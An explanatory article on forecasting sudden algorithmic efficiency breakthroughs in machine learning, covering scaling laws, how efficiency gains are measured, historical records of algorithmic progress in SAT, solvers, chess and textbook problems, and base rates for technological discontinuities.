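# Forecasting unexpected algorithmic breakthroughs in machine learning efficiency

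## What has to be forecast: efficiency gains, lumpiness and surprise

Machine learning systems learn from examples, and training them takes a very large amount of computation. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same ability with less computation, and each such saving is an efficiency gain. Most gains are modest, but occasionally a single idea reduces the computation needed severalfold. Forecasting an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough means estimating the probability that, within a stated period, somebody will find a method that makes one of these large reductions, such as reaching a given ability with a tenth of the computation.

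The speed of efficiency progress matters to anyone who plans around AI, because computation is expensive and fairly easy to count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, points out that fast progress in methods would let leading developers reach a given capability with much less computation, and so earlier. If the methods are easy to copy, others would follow soon after. Nobody knows the current speed well. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

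### Compute, capability and loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A modern model is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple way to estimate training compute. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working back through the network to correct the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6ND FLOP, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a billion parameters and twenty billion tokens. The largest runs have now likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International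 AI Safety Report 2026*.

Comparing the compute that two methods use requires holding the result constant. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. They found that the compute later designs needed to reach that accuracy had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019.

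Researchers usually evaluate language models by their loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a test text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5% on the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

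A scaling law relates loss to the resources spent. Kaplan and colleagues found that, over many orders of magnitude, loss fell roughly as compute to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowered loss by about 11%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds a floor below which loss cannot fall. The loss above that floor forms a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, although the slope differs between experimental settings and the law is only a local fit. Because the exponent is so small, a slight improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. Under the 0.05 exponent, a method that lowers loss by 5% with the same compute has the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8.

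Two network designs come up often. The LSTM (long short-term memory), introduced in 1997, processes text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, using gates to control what the memory keeps, takes in and passes on. The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, processes the tokens of a passage at the same time and uses an operation called attention to link each token directly to the others. Training can therefore run in parallel across many chips, and information from the start of a passage does not have to pass through a long chain of steps. Most of today's large language models are Transformers or close relatives.

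### The efficiency gain

If an old method reaches some level of performance with compute C and a new method reaches it with C/f, the efficiency gain is f. For example, if the old method took 10²¹ FLOP and the new one takes 2.5 × 10²⁰, the gain is 4. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same convention, calling an algorithm two times better if it gets the same result with half the compute. Another name for f is the compute-equivalent gain, and the old method is the reference algorithm. Developers can also keep compute the same and take the gain as extra capability, in which case the "effective compute" is f times the physical compute.

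Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat f as a function of C, because the gain may differ between a small training run and a large one. Scaling laws show why. Let the old method's excess loss be A·C^(−a) and the new method's B·C^(−b). Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of the compute budgets gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

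If the exponents a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every size of run, so the improvement is scale-invariant. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute, and the improvement is scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 for the LSTM and the Transformer, respectively. With these exponents, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

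Because efficiency gains depend on scale, their measured size also depends on the direction of comparison. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* asks which is larger, the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match those of 2024 or the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching those of 2020, and leaves the question open for lack of experiments. If the power laws hold with the exponents above, the extra compute is larger. For example, if the new method needs a tenth of the compute to match the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP, the old method needs about 24 times as much compute to match the new one at 10²⁰ FLOP. The measured gain also depends on the performance level. The same essay shows a case in image classification where the halving time of the required compute varies tenfold with the accuracy threshold. The reference algorithm matters too, since a series of models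 can show rapid gains against an LSTM but none against a plain Transformer. A claim that a method is ten times more efficient therefore needs to specify the benchmark, performance level, reference algorithm and amount of compute.

Successive gains multiply, so their logarithms add. The designs that held the efficiency record in Hernandez and Brown's study make a convenient example (the last two columns follow from their figures by arithmetic):

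| Design | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over the previous record | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3× | 4.3× | 39% |
| MobileNet v1 | 11× | 2.6× | 25% |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21× | 1.9× | 17% |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25× | 1.2× | 5% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44× | 1.8× | 15% |

Any measure of unevenness must give equal proportional gains the same weight wherever they fall in the sequence, and logarithms do this. Plain subtraction would credit EfficientNet with 19 of the 43 points between 1 and 44 and GoogLeNet with barely 3, even though GoogLeNet cut the compute needed by a factor of more than four and EfficientNet by a factor of less than two.

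The logarithms of efficiency gains can be added only when each gain is measured on top of the one before. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of improvements one at a time and multiplied the results to get 21.7×, but the same improvements together gave 7.9×. A forecaster who adds the logarithms of headline gains from separate papers will overestimate the combined gain.

### Algorithms, data and the remainder

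Algorithmic progress, in the strict sense, means better model designs and training methods. Software progress also includes better training data. Many published figures for "algorithmic progress" measure software progress, because researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement growth in compute does not explain. That remainder includes everything they did not measure separately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the Solow residual in economics, which is the growth in output that growth in capital and labour does not explain. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that calling the remainder "algorithmic progress" is misleading.

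*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) trained small models on every pairing of seven public model recipes with seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on fairly easy question-answering benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a 12.0× gain and the newer recipes 3.7×. Here too the separate gains do not simply multiply. Their product is about 44×, but the joint improvement, which Patel and Han put at 1.57× a year, compounds to about 15× over the six years. They also caution that data quality may matter less for large models. The gain from a new architecture can be quite different from the total savings in compute, so a rate measured for one should not be used to forecast the other.

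Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also makes efficiency gains harder to measure. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the original BERT language model with about 3% of its training compute. That is a gain of more than thirty times only if the compute used to train BERT is left out. Distillation also does not by itself produce a model more capable than the larger one.

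### Lumpiness and surprise

A history of efficiency gains is lumpy if a few large changes account for most of the total gain, measured in logarithms. Surprise is the difference between what happened and a forecast that somebody stated beforehand. Large jumps can be foreseen and gradual progress can be unpredictable, although people often assume the opposite.

A lumpy process can be forecast as a rate. Seismologists can't predict the day of the next large earthquake on a well-studied fault, but they can estimate the chance of one in the next thirty years and, over many faults, be about right. Forecasts of a smooth process can still be wrong if the forecaster has its slope wrong. Someone who expects efficiency to double each year when it steadily triples will predict a 32× gain after five years and see 243×. Something like this seems to have happened with image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown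 report that most researchers found the gains surprisingly high and also surprisingly regular.

Progress in language models may well be lumpier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies frequently find gains of around 1.2×, sometimes around 2× and occasionally around 10×. A single 10× gain equals twelve or thirteen 1.2× gains compounded, so the rare large gains could account for much of the total even if most weeks pass without one. According to the essay, Amodei's overall yearly rate is doubtful and may count some hardware improvements twice.

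A forecaster can miss a discovery entirely because nobody had considered the idea, or can anticipate the idea but get the date wrong. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and comparatively little into more data, and a team at DeepMind did not correct the balance until 2022. The February 2026 essay suggests that the correction took two years partly because the error did little harm until training runs became very large, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs. A forecaster can also misjudge the size of an improvement, which can remain uncertain even after the discovery is public. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent improvement may look modest in small experiments, so even people who have read the paper may not yet know how much it will help at larger scales.

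A discontinuity is a jump in a trend, and its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. A 10× gain equals 2.1 years of progress in a field that improves 3× a year, and 5.7 years in one that improves 1.5× a year.

### Two fields with the same average

Imagine two fields that both gain 3× a year on average, taking the average in logarithms. Field A advances in twelve monthly steps of about 1.1×. Field B stands still except for jumps of 10×, which arrive at random, one every 2.1 years on average. The interval follows from the rate: tripling is 0.477 of a factor of ten in logarithms, so B needs 0.477 jumps a year. That number is B's hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that somebody makes a discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of at least one jump within t years is

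1 − e^(−h·t)

For one year this gives 1 − e^(−0.477), or about 38%. In field A the chance of a 10× jump is zero.

A gains 3× every year, while B gains nothing in 62% of years, has one jump in 30% and has two or more in 8%. The median year in B brings no gain, but the arithmetic mean of its yearly gains is about 73×, because a year with two jumps counts as 100× and a year with three as 1,000×. An "average gain" for a lumpy field is therefore ambiguous unless the type of average is stated. Over ten years A gains 59,000×. B's ten-year gain is centred on the same figure, but one standard deviation either way runs from about 400× to 9 million×.

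Even a forecaster who knows everything about field B, including how large its jumps are, can do no better on timing than to give a 38% chance of a jump every year. A quiet spell should not change her forecast. If the yearly chance is constant, four years without a jump happen about 15% of the time, and the next year's chance is still 38%. A forecaster who has to infer the rate from the record is worse off, because about one in eleven five-year records from field B would contain no jump and make it look like a field where jumps do not occur.

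Real fields mix small steps with jumps of varying size, and their hazard rates can drift as conditions change. A probability for a jump in machine learning efficiency therefore draws on the following inputs:

1. How uneven algorithmic gains have been in other fields of computing, some of which have records going back decades.
2. A base rate for sudden jumps, meaning how often they have happened in a stated set of comparable cases.
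3. The yearly gain in machine learning efficiency, which fixes how large a jump has to be to stand out from the trend.
4. The share of that gain that came from a few large changes.
5. The record of earlier forecasters: what they foresaw, and what they missed.
6. The number of researchers, and the returns to research: how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.
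7. Experiment compute, the computation researchers use to test ideas as distinct from the final training run, together with the extent to which AI systems take over the research.
8. Some allowance for a jump unlike any in the record.

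## Learning from other computing fields: how uneven algorithmic gains have been

Machine learning has only a short record of efficiency gains, but some other fields of computing have records going back decades. Two surveys of those fields reach different conclusions about how unevenly the gains arrived. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied standard textbook problems and found large but infrequent improvements, with almost no improvement for about half the problems. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at contests, benchmarks and records, and found mostly small improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve over a few years. Because the surveys measured different things, a forecaster who uses either one needs to know which measure is closer to machine learning.

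### Textbook problems

Sherry and Thompson rate an algorithm by its worst-case complexity, which is how fast the number of steps grows with input size, n, for the hardest inputs, ignoring constant factors. Comparing every item in a list with every other takes about n²/2 steps, written as O(n²), and a good sorting method takes O(n log n). For a million items, these are roughly 10¹² and 2 × 10⁷ steps without constant factors, so replacing the first method with the second cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 50,000.

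"How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?" (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks to identify important problems and more than 1,137 research papers to trace how their solutions had improved. It covers 113 families, each containing the algorithms that solve one problem exactly. It excludes approximate answers, savings in memory, and methods that only spread the same work over more processors. The average family has eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements after the first, because most new algorithms did not lower the worst-case complexity. Just under half the families made little or no progress, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Gains that large typically came when the first algorithm took exponential time, so that each extra item multiplied the work, and a later one took polynomial time, such as n² or n³.

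One example is the problem of finding the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a brute-force solution that took O(n³) steps. Within two years, he had found an O(n²) method and Michael Shamos an O(n log n) one, and in 1982 Jay Kadane found an O(n) method. For a list of a million numbers, these three improvements cut the number of steps by factors of a million, about 50,000 and about 20. On a logarithmic scale, Grenander's improvement accounted for half of the total gain, and the first two together for almost 90%. The complexity can't be improved further, because any method has to read all n numbers. Averaged over 1977 to 2019, the total gain is 93% a year, but all of it came in three jumps by 1982.

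Sherry and Thompson also estimate something close to a hazard rate. Between 1940 and 2019, a problem whose best algorithm took cubic time had on average a 1.55% chance per year of moving to quadratic time. That is about a 14% chance over a decade of a millionfold speedup when n is a million. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, but the share fell in later decades. The easy discoveries may have run out, or researchers may have turned to approximate methods.

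Many families had also reached their limit. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites follow-up work which found that around half of the problems already have algorithms with the best possible complexity. This makes the survey less useful as a base rate, because we can learn little from finished problems about how often discoveries occur while a problem is still open, and nobody has shown that methods for training neural networks are close to such a limit.

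The measured rate depends heavily on the size of the input:

| Input size | Median yearly gain | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The discoveries are the same in every row, but they save more as the problem size n grows. Going from O(n) to O(log n) saves a factor of two when n is 4 and a factor of four when n is 16. In nearest-neighbour search, the total improvement is 15× for a hundred points and about 4 million× for a hundred million. These improvements depend on scale, like the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

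### Contests, benchmarks and records

Grace collected whatever measurements of real performance she could find up to 2013. Her fields included Boolean satisfiability (SAT) and mixed integer programming. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Engineers use it to check chip designs, for example. Mixed integer programming is the problem of finding the best plan under linear constraints when some quantities, such as the number of lorries to send, must be whole numbers. Linear programming is the easier version without the whole-number requirement.

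| Field | Progress up to 2013 | How evenly it came |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 5–15% less solving time a year in contests | Very different from one problem to the next |
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year | Smooth from the 1960s, then one jump in 2008 and little after it |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year | Fairly even over a few years |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Fairly even, but with far more computing time |
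| Physics simulation | Methods contributed about as much as hardware | Unclear |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed doubled every year | Some software versions gained over five times as much as others |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Occasional jumps in computer vision |

She estimates overall that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. The comparison is logarithmic, so where new hardware made a task ten times faster, new algorithms made it a further three to ten times faster. The estimate is rough, and AI Impacts repeated it "with low confidence" and without updating it in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017). For factoring, the computing time behind the records grew about ten-thousandfold after 1990, and she could not say how much of the progress was algorithmic. Her main source on physics was a report arguing for more simulation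 funding, so its examples may have been chosen to impress. One of them is well outside her range. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped up simulations of magnetic spin systems a thousandfold, and better algorithms sped them up a further ten-millionfold.

Progress also looks less smooth at the level of individual problems. For SAT, Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive contests, two years apart. Times fell by an average of 35%, or 19% a year, somewhat more than the 5–15% she gives in her summary. Individual results were spread almost evenly between no change and a near-total reduction, and a few problems took longer the second time. Problems that had taken under a second improved by 9% a year, and those that had taken over a hundred seconds improved by 24%.

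The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva compiled a longer record, which has much larger jumps. One circuit problem took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a speedup of about 16,000 times in two years and then 11 times in the next five. Marques-Silva chose his problems to illustrate fast progress. Grace could not establish which computers he used, but no computer became thousands of times faster in two years. Every solver from 1994 to 2008 failed on another problem in the same set.

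Chess is the clearest case of a jump in an otherwise smooth series. A lead of 200 Elo rating points means an expected score of about 76%. On equal hardware, a 2006 version of the program Rybka was about 200 points weaker than a later version, and Grace found that virtually all the progress after 2006 came in one step, with the release of Deep Rybka 3 in 2008. If software had earlier supplied half of the 50 points gained each year, 200 points equals about eight years of software progress. One of the main rating lists switched to faster computers at the same time, which raised its average program rating by 120 points, so a forecaster using only that list would have misjudged the size of the jump.

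In Go, a yearly challenge offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players with a handicap. The winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, then did not change over another three years. Part of that unevenness came from the rules, which only allowed steps of two stones. The data end three years before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, so it would be a mistake to treat one stone a year as a stable rate of progress.

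### Why the two pictures differ

Several of Grace's fast-moving fields would show almost no progress under the rules Sherry and Thompson use. Sherry and Thompson count a move from one exponential algorithm to a faster exponential one as no effective improvement, because both are too slow to be practical at the input sizes they consider. Every known method for SAT and mixed integer programming takes exponential time on the worst inputs, so decades of work on both count as no improvement by this measure. Users of the software have still seen enormous gains, partly because the problems that come up in practice are rarely the worst ones. Between discoveries, developers also keep making small improvements that speed up the programs, such as a better order of search, a shortcut for a common structure or more efficient use of memory.

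Nearly all the theoretical progress on matrix multiplication came in 1969 and between 1978 and 1990. Multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, with N rows and N columns takes N³ multiplications by the method taught in school. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two blocks with seven multiplications rather than eight, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. From 1978 several researchers lowered it further in stages, until Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached 2.376 in 1990. Later records have lowered it by less than another 0.01. For N = 1,000, ignoring constants, Strassen's method reduces the work by a factor of 3.8 compared with the school method, and Coppersmith and Winograd's reduces it by a factor of 75. The records since 1990 together add only about 3%.

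The 1990 record made no difference in practice. Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation of the 1990 algorithm or its successors, because the constant factors that the notation leaves out are huge. Programmers have instead sped up matrix multiplication by writing routines that fit the processor closely. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) lists such routines among the sources of progress in its field. These gains don't change the exponent, so a forecaster using the theoretical record would have expected a jump in 1990 that never reached users and missed the improvements from better routines.

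Matrix multiplication is unusual in this respect. Sherry and Thompson could count the steps, including constants, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of their algorithm families, and they found nearly the same gains as without the constants. They caution that constants may matter more in the remaining families, because complicated algorithms tend to have large constants and steps that are hard to count.

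Linear programming shows a similar mismatch between theory and practice. The ellipsoid method is guaranteed to run in polynomial time, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) notes that no implementation has performed satisfactorily despite serious attempts. Researchers got impressive results with new versions of the dual simplex algorithm, which has no such guarantee.

Averaging accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Hernandez and Brown point out that the smooth record of one family of solvers over 21 years comes partly from combining many problems of different difficulty. Suppose a benchmark contains a thousand problems, and each gets 1,000 times faster in a single jump at a random moment in a twenty-year period. The geometric mean of the speeds then rises by a nearly steady 41% a year, so an analyst who saw only that average would conclude that jumps do not happen.

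The choice of fields matters too. Textbooks include problems because they are instructive, and sometimes nobody has worked on those problems for years. Fields with contests and commercial software attract steady effort, and people tend to publish speed records when the results are good. Grace warns that many of her figures are probably optimistic for this reason.

### Old programs against new ones

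Since 2013, researchers have tried to separate software gains from hardware gains more carefully by running old programs on new computers. Koch and colleagues ran the best solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on the same machine, and compared the fastest old program with the fastest new one on each problem. The new solvers were about 9 times faster for linear programming and about 50 times faster for mixed integer programming. Hardware contributed a further factor of about 20. Over twenty years, the annual gains were roughly 12% for linear programming software, 22% for mixed integer programming software and 16% for hardware. On a log scale, the algorithmic gains were 73% and 131% as large as the hardware gain, so linear programming is within Grace's range and mixed integer programming is above it.

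These averages cover only problems that the old programs could solve. In a standard collection of 240 mixed integer problems, there were 149 that no old solver could solve within 24 hours, and the new programs now solve many such problems within seconds. According to Koch and colleagues, a difficult problem almost always first becomes solvable because of a better algorithm. Software and hardware improvements then steadily reduce the solving time until the problem counts as easy, after which only hardware makes much difference. The average speed-up therefore depends on which problems the researcher includes. As Koch and colleagues note, one can reach any speed-up factor by adding more problems that the old programs cannot solve and allowing more running time. An earlier study of mixed integer software found an average gain of 12× between 1997 and 2002, but 528× on problems that had originally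 taken more than 27 hours.

Steady algorithmic progress can also slow sharply. A much-quoted example is a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of Sherry and Thompson's survey, repeats the usual breakdown of this gain, a factor of about 1,000 from faster processors and 43,000 from better algorithms. Slides from the solver company Gurobi (2017) split the algorithmic gain into 480× by 1997 and a further 91× by 2003, which is close to a doubling every year in both periods. The same slides report little progress in linear programming algorithms since 2004, so a forecast made in 2003 by extrapolating the previous fifteen years would have been badly wrong. The example probably became famous because its gains were so large, and typical models improved less.

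Commercial interests also affect this evidence. According to Hernandez and Brown, the head of Gurobi designed and analysed the benchmark behind the 21-year record. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a talk updated in March 2026, Mittelmann (2019) recounts how Gurobi used a selection of 99 problems to advertise itself as 2.69 times faster than one rival and 5.51 times faster than another. The company apologised, and both rivals withdrew from his benchmarks. Mittelmann also worries about programs tuned to the test problems. In late 2025 a solver called OptVerse finished 14% ahead of its nearest competitor, but when he reran the same problems with their rows and columns reshuffled, it took 72% longer than that competitor.

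For SAT, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, borrowed old computers from colleagues and gave each program 900 seconds on each of 200 problems. The table gives the number solved by the weakest and the strongest of three programs in each group:

| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs from 1996–2003 | 37–73 | 71–93 |
| Programs from 2016–2019 | 77–106 | 188–195 |

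Twenty years of software progress improved SAT solving about as much as twenty years of hardware progress, or slightly more. But this comparison misses an earlier change that researchers call a revolution. In the late 1990s, SAT solvers began to learn from contradictions. When a line of search fails, the program records the reason as a new constraint and never repeats that mistake. The old programs in the test came after this change or already used its main idea. To see its effect, Fichte and colleagues ran a set of solvers that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style. On the 2019 computer, his basic solver without learning solved 4 problems and the one with learning solved 98. That gap overstates the effect of learning alone, since simplifying the formulas beforehand raised the older method from 4 to 45. A forecaster who looked only at the main result would class SAT as a field of steady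 progress, but would have classed it as uneven if the record had started five years earlier.

### Accepting approximate answers

Neural networks almost never give exact answers with guarantees, so Li and colleagues' work on approximation might seem the closest comparison. They surveyed 118 problems to see how much time a program can save by returning a slightly wrong answer. The best-known case is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route no more than 1.5 times the shortest.

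Gains like this are rare. Approximation has brought significant improvements for about a fifth of the problems. When Li and colleagues converted the gains over the best exact algorithm into yearly rates, they found no noticeable speed-up for 85 to 90% of problems, rates above 1,000% a year for several, and very few in between. They suggest this is a reason to be sceptical that deep learning will find good approximations across a wide range of applications. Their argument is strongest where users need a guarantee, because the survey counts only methods with a proven bound on the error. Developers of SAT and integer programming solvers have made large gains on typical inputs without proving anything about the worst ones.

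### Which field resembles machine learning

Across all these fields, Ho and colleagues find that algorithmic progress has often been equivalent to doubling available computation every one to two years, though some fields have stagnated. This average helps somewhat in forecasting the trend but very little in estimating the chance of a jump, because the same history can look smooth or uneven depending on the measure.

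Measured performance is more relevant than worst-case complexity to most questions about training efficiency. Developers care how much compute a model needs to reach a certain loss on ordinary text, which depends little on the worst case. They also tune constantly, as solver companies do, and the loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions. The solver and SAT records are therefore a better guide than the textbook problems, and they suggest that most years will bring an accumulation of modest gains.

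A new trick in integer programming usually helps only some problems, so average solver performance moves slowly. A new network architecture can improve nearly all of a model's predictions at once, much as a new chess engine plays every game better. Chess may therefore be a better guide than solver benchmarks to how a jump in machine learning would look, and it has had one jump worth several years of progress. In their textbook survey, Sherry and Thompson single out machine learning as an area where algorithmic improvement has probably been particularly important, because its datasets are large. If an improvement helps more at larger scale, its benefit keeps growing for years after the discovery as training runs grow, and a single discovery can appear as a smooth trend in the results.

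Grace's pages on machine learning show how much it can matter whether a question is about accuracy or efficiency. The accuracy of programs that parse sentences rose from 90% in 1992 to 93% in 2008, and experts described steadily diminishing returns. In 2012, AlexNet reached an error rate of about 15% in a large image contest, when everyone else was at about 25%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method behind it, wrote that the whole field was stunned, but he credited the result to a well-established technique combined with a very efficient implementation on graphics processors, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks. The jump in accuracy was dramatic, but it is much less clear that efficiency also jumped, because the winners used far more computation.

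Average loss on a broad sample of text is therefore comparable to the records for chess engines and whole solver benchmarks. Predicting when a model trained with a fixed amount of compute will first manage a particular task is more like predicting when a single SAT or integer programming problem will be solved. Solvers usually failed on such a problem for years and then solved it in seconds. A forecaster should therefore expect far more jumps on particular tasks than in average loss, even if the underlying research is exactly the same.

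## Setting a base rate for sudden jumps

The computing records contain only a handful of clear jumps, too few to show how often jumps happen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) is a much larger collection, ranging from pyramids and sailing ships to particle accelerators. The group compiled it to learn how likely a sudden jump in AI might be.

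### How AI Impacts counted jumps

AI Impacts (2019) began by collecting about ninety suggested examples of sudden jumps from questions on Facebook and Quora, personal communications, a bounty and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. It never finished investigating about fifty of these. For each technology it investigated, it chose metrics with usable historical data, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day.

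They then went through each series point by point. At every point they judged whether progress so far had been linear or exponential, calculated its average yearly rate, and compared the new point with what that rate would have predicted:

size of discontinuity = (progress since the last data point ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years since the last data point

Suppose a metric had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now at 800. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

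Because of the subtraction, a field that stands still for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once has no discontinuity. The method measures departures from a trend, not lumpiness. Field B, which is imaginary and advances only in jumps of 10×, would never appear in the results, because each jump equals only about two years of its average progress.

AI Impacts recorded every discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and called those of more than a hundred years "large". It called a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new point really departed from it.

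| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 2 |

One event can cause discontinuities in several metrics. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, and the 14 that were both large and robust came from 10 events.

One of the ten was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, made by John Alcock and Arthur Brown in 1919. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Alcock and Brown's modified bomber crossed in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. For the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean, AI Impacts puts the discontinuity at 351 years. But aeroplanes themselves had improved gradually. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress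 in history* that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes couldn't affect the record until they could fly some 1,600 miles, and by then their speed had been improving for many years. A forecaster who tracked the speed and range of aeroplanes separately might have seen the jump coming, as Grace argues about the first intercontinental missile in 1957.

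Nuclear weapons were another discontinuity. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first nuclear weapons in 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace lists several possible reasons: physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, and by the time people understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. The Manhattan Project also cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The result depends on the metric, because nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect, although the evidence on cost is weak.

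Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither had a ten-year discontinuity. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition. The 2008 jump in chess was worth about eight years of software progress on equal hardware, but it was four years ahead of the trend on the rating list AI Impacts used.

Ten years of progress at once is a very high threshold in a fast-moving field. Even if efficiency improves only 1.5× a year, ten years of progress is 58× and a hundred years is about 4 × 10¹⁷. A 10× gain in training efficiency would be extremely valuable to developers but too small for AI Impacts to record, so a forecaster can't use these frequencies directly as the chance of such a gain. She would need to know how often trends jump ahead by two to six years, which is equivalent to a 10× gain. Grace lists the distribution of smaller steps among the questions still to investigate.

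### Why the frequencies are an upper bound

On average, AI Impacts found 0.001 large robust discontinuities per trend per year, or one in 1,000 years. This average counts each trend equally, however long its record. Dividing the number of discontinuities by the total years across all metrics gives about 0.0002 per year, or one in 5,000 years, though AI Impacts cautions that this figure depends heavily on how many ancient years with poor data one includes.

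A bigger problem is that AI Impacts chose trends it thought might contain large discontinuities. Imagine 1,000 trends, of which 12 contain a large, robust discontinuity. People looking for sudden progress might find all 12, investigate 26 others that turned out to be smooth, and report a rate of 32% when the true rate is 1.2%. They could also report 32% if the true rate were 20%. AI Impacts therefore describes its results as a loose upper bound, and we can't tell how loose from its counts alone.

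The count may also be too low, because the researchers studied some trends over short periods and did not call a discontinuity robust when the earlier data were too poor to show a clear trend. Grace reports that the team found many discontinuities where it was not particularly looking for them, and she came to think they were more common than she had previously believed.

The base rate also depends on the type of metric. The 16 AI Impacts trends that tracked particular product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Training efficiency is more like the amount of cotton cleaned per person per day, which AI Impacts classes as a measure of how well a product does its main job. Of the six trends in that class, two had a discontinuity of more than ten years, and none had a discontinuity of more than a hundred.

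The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list compiled without jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's material on the history of technology, read briefly about each, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, equivalent to 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust discontinuities, which gave him 4 in 50, or about 10% after rounding. These are one person's quick judgements, and Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities had made him see too many.

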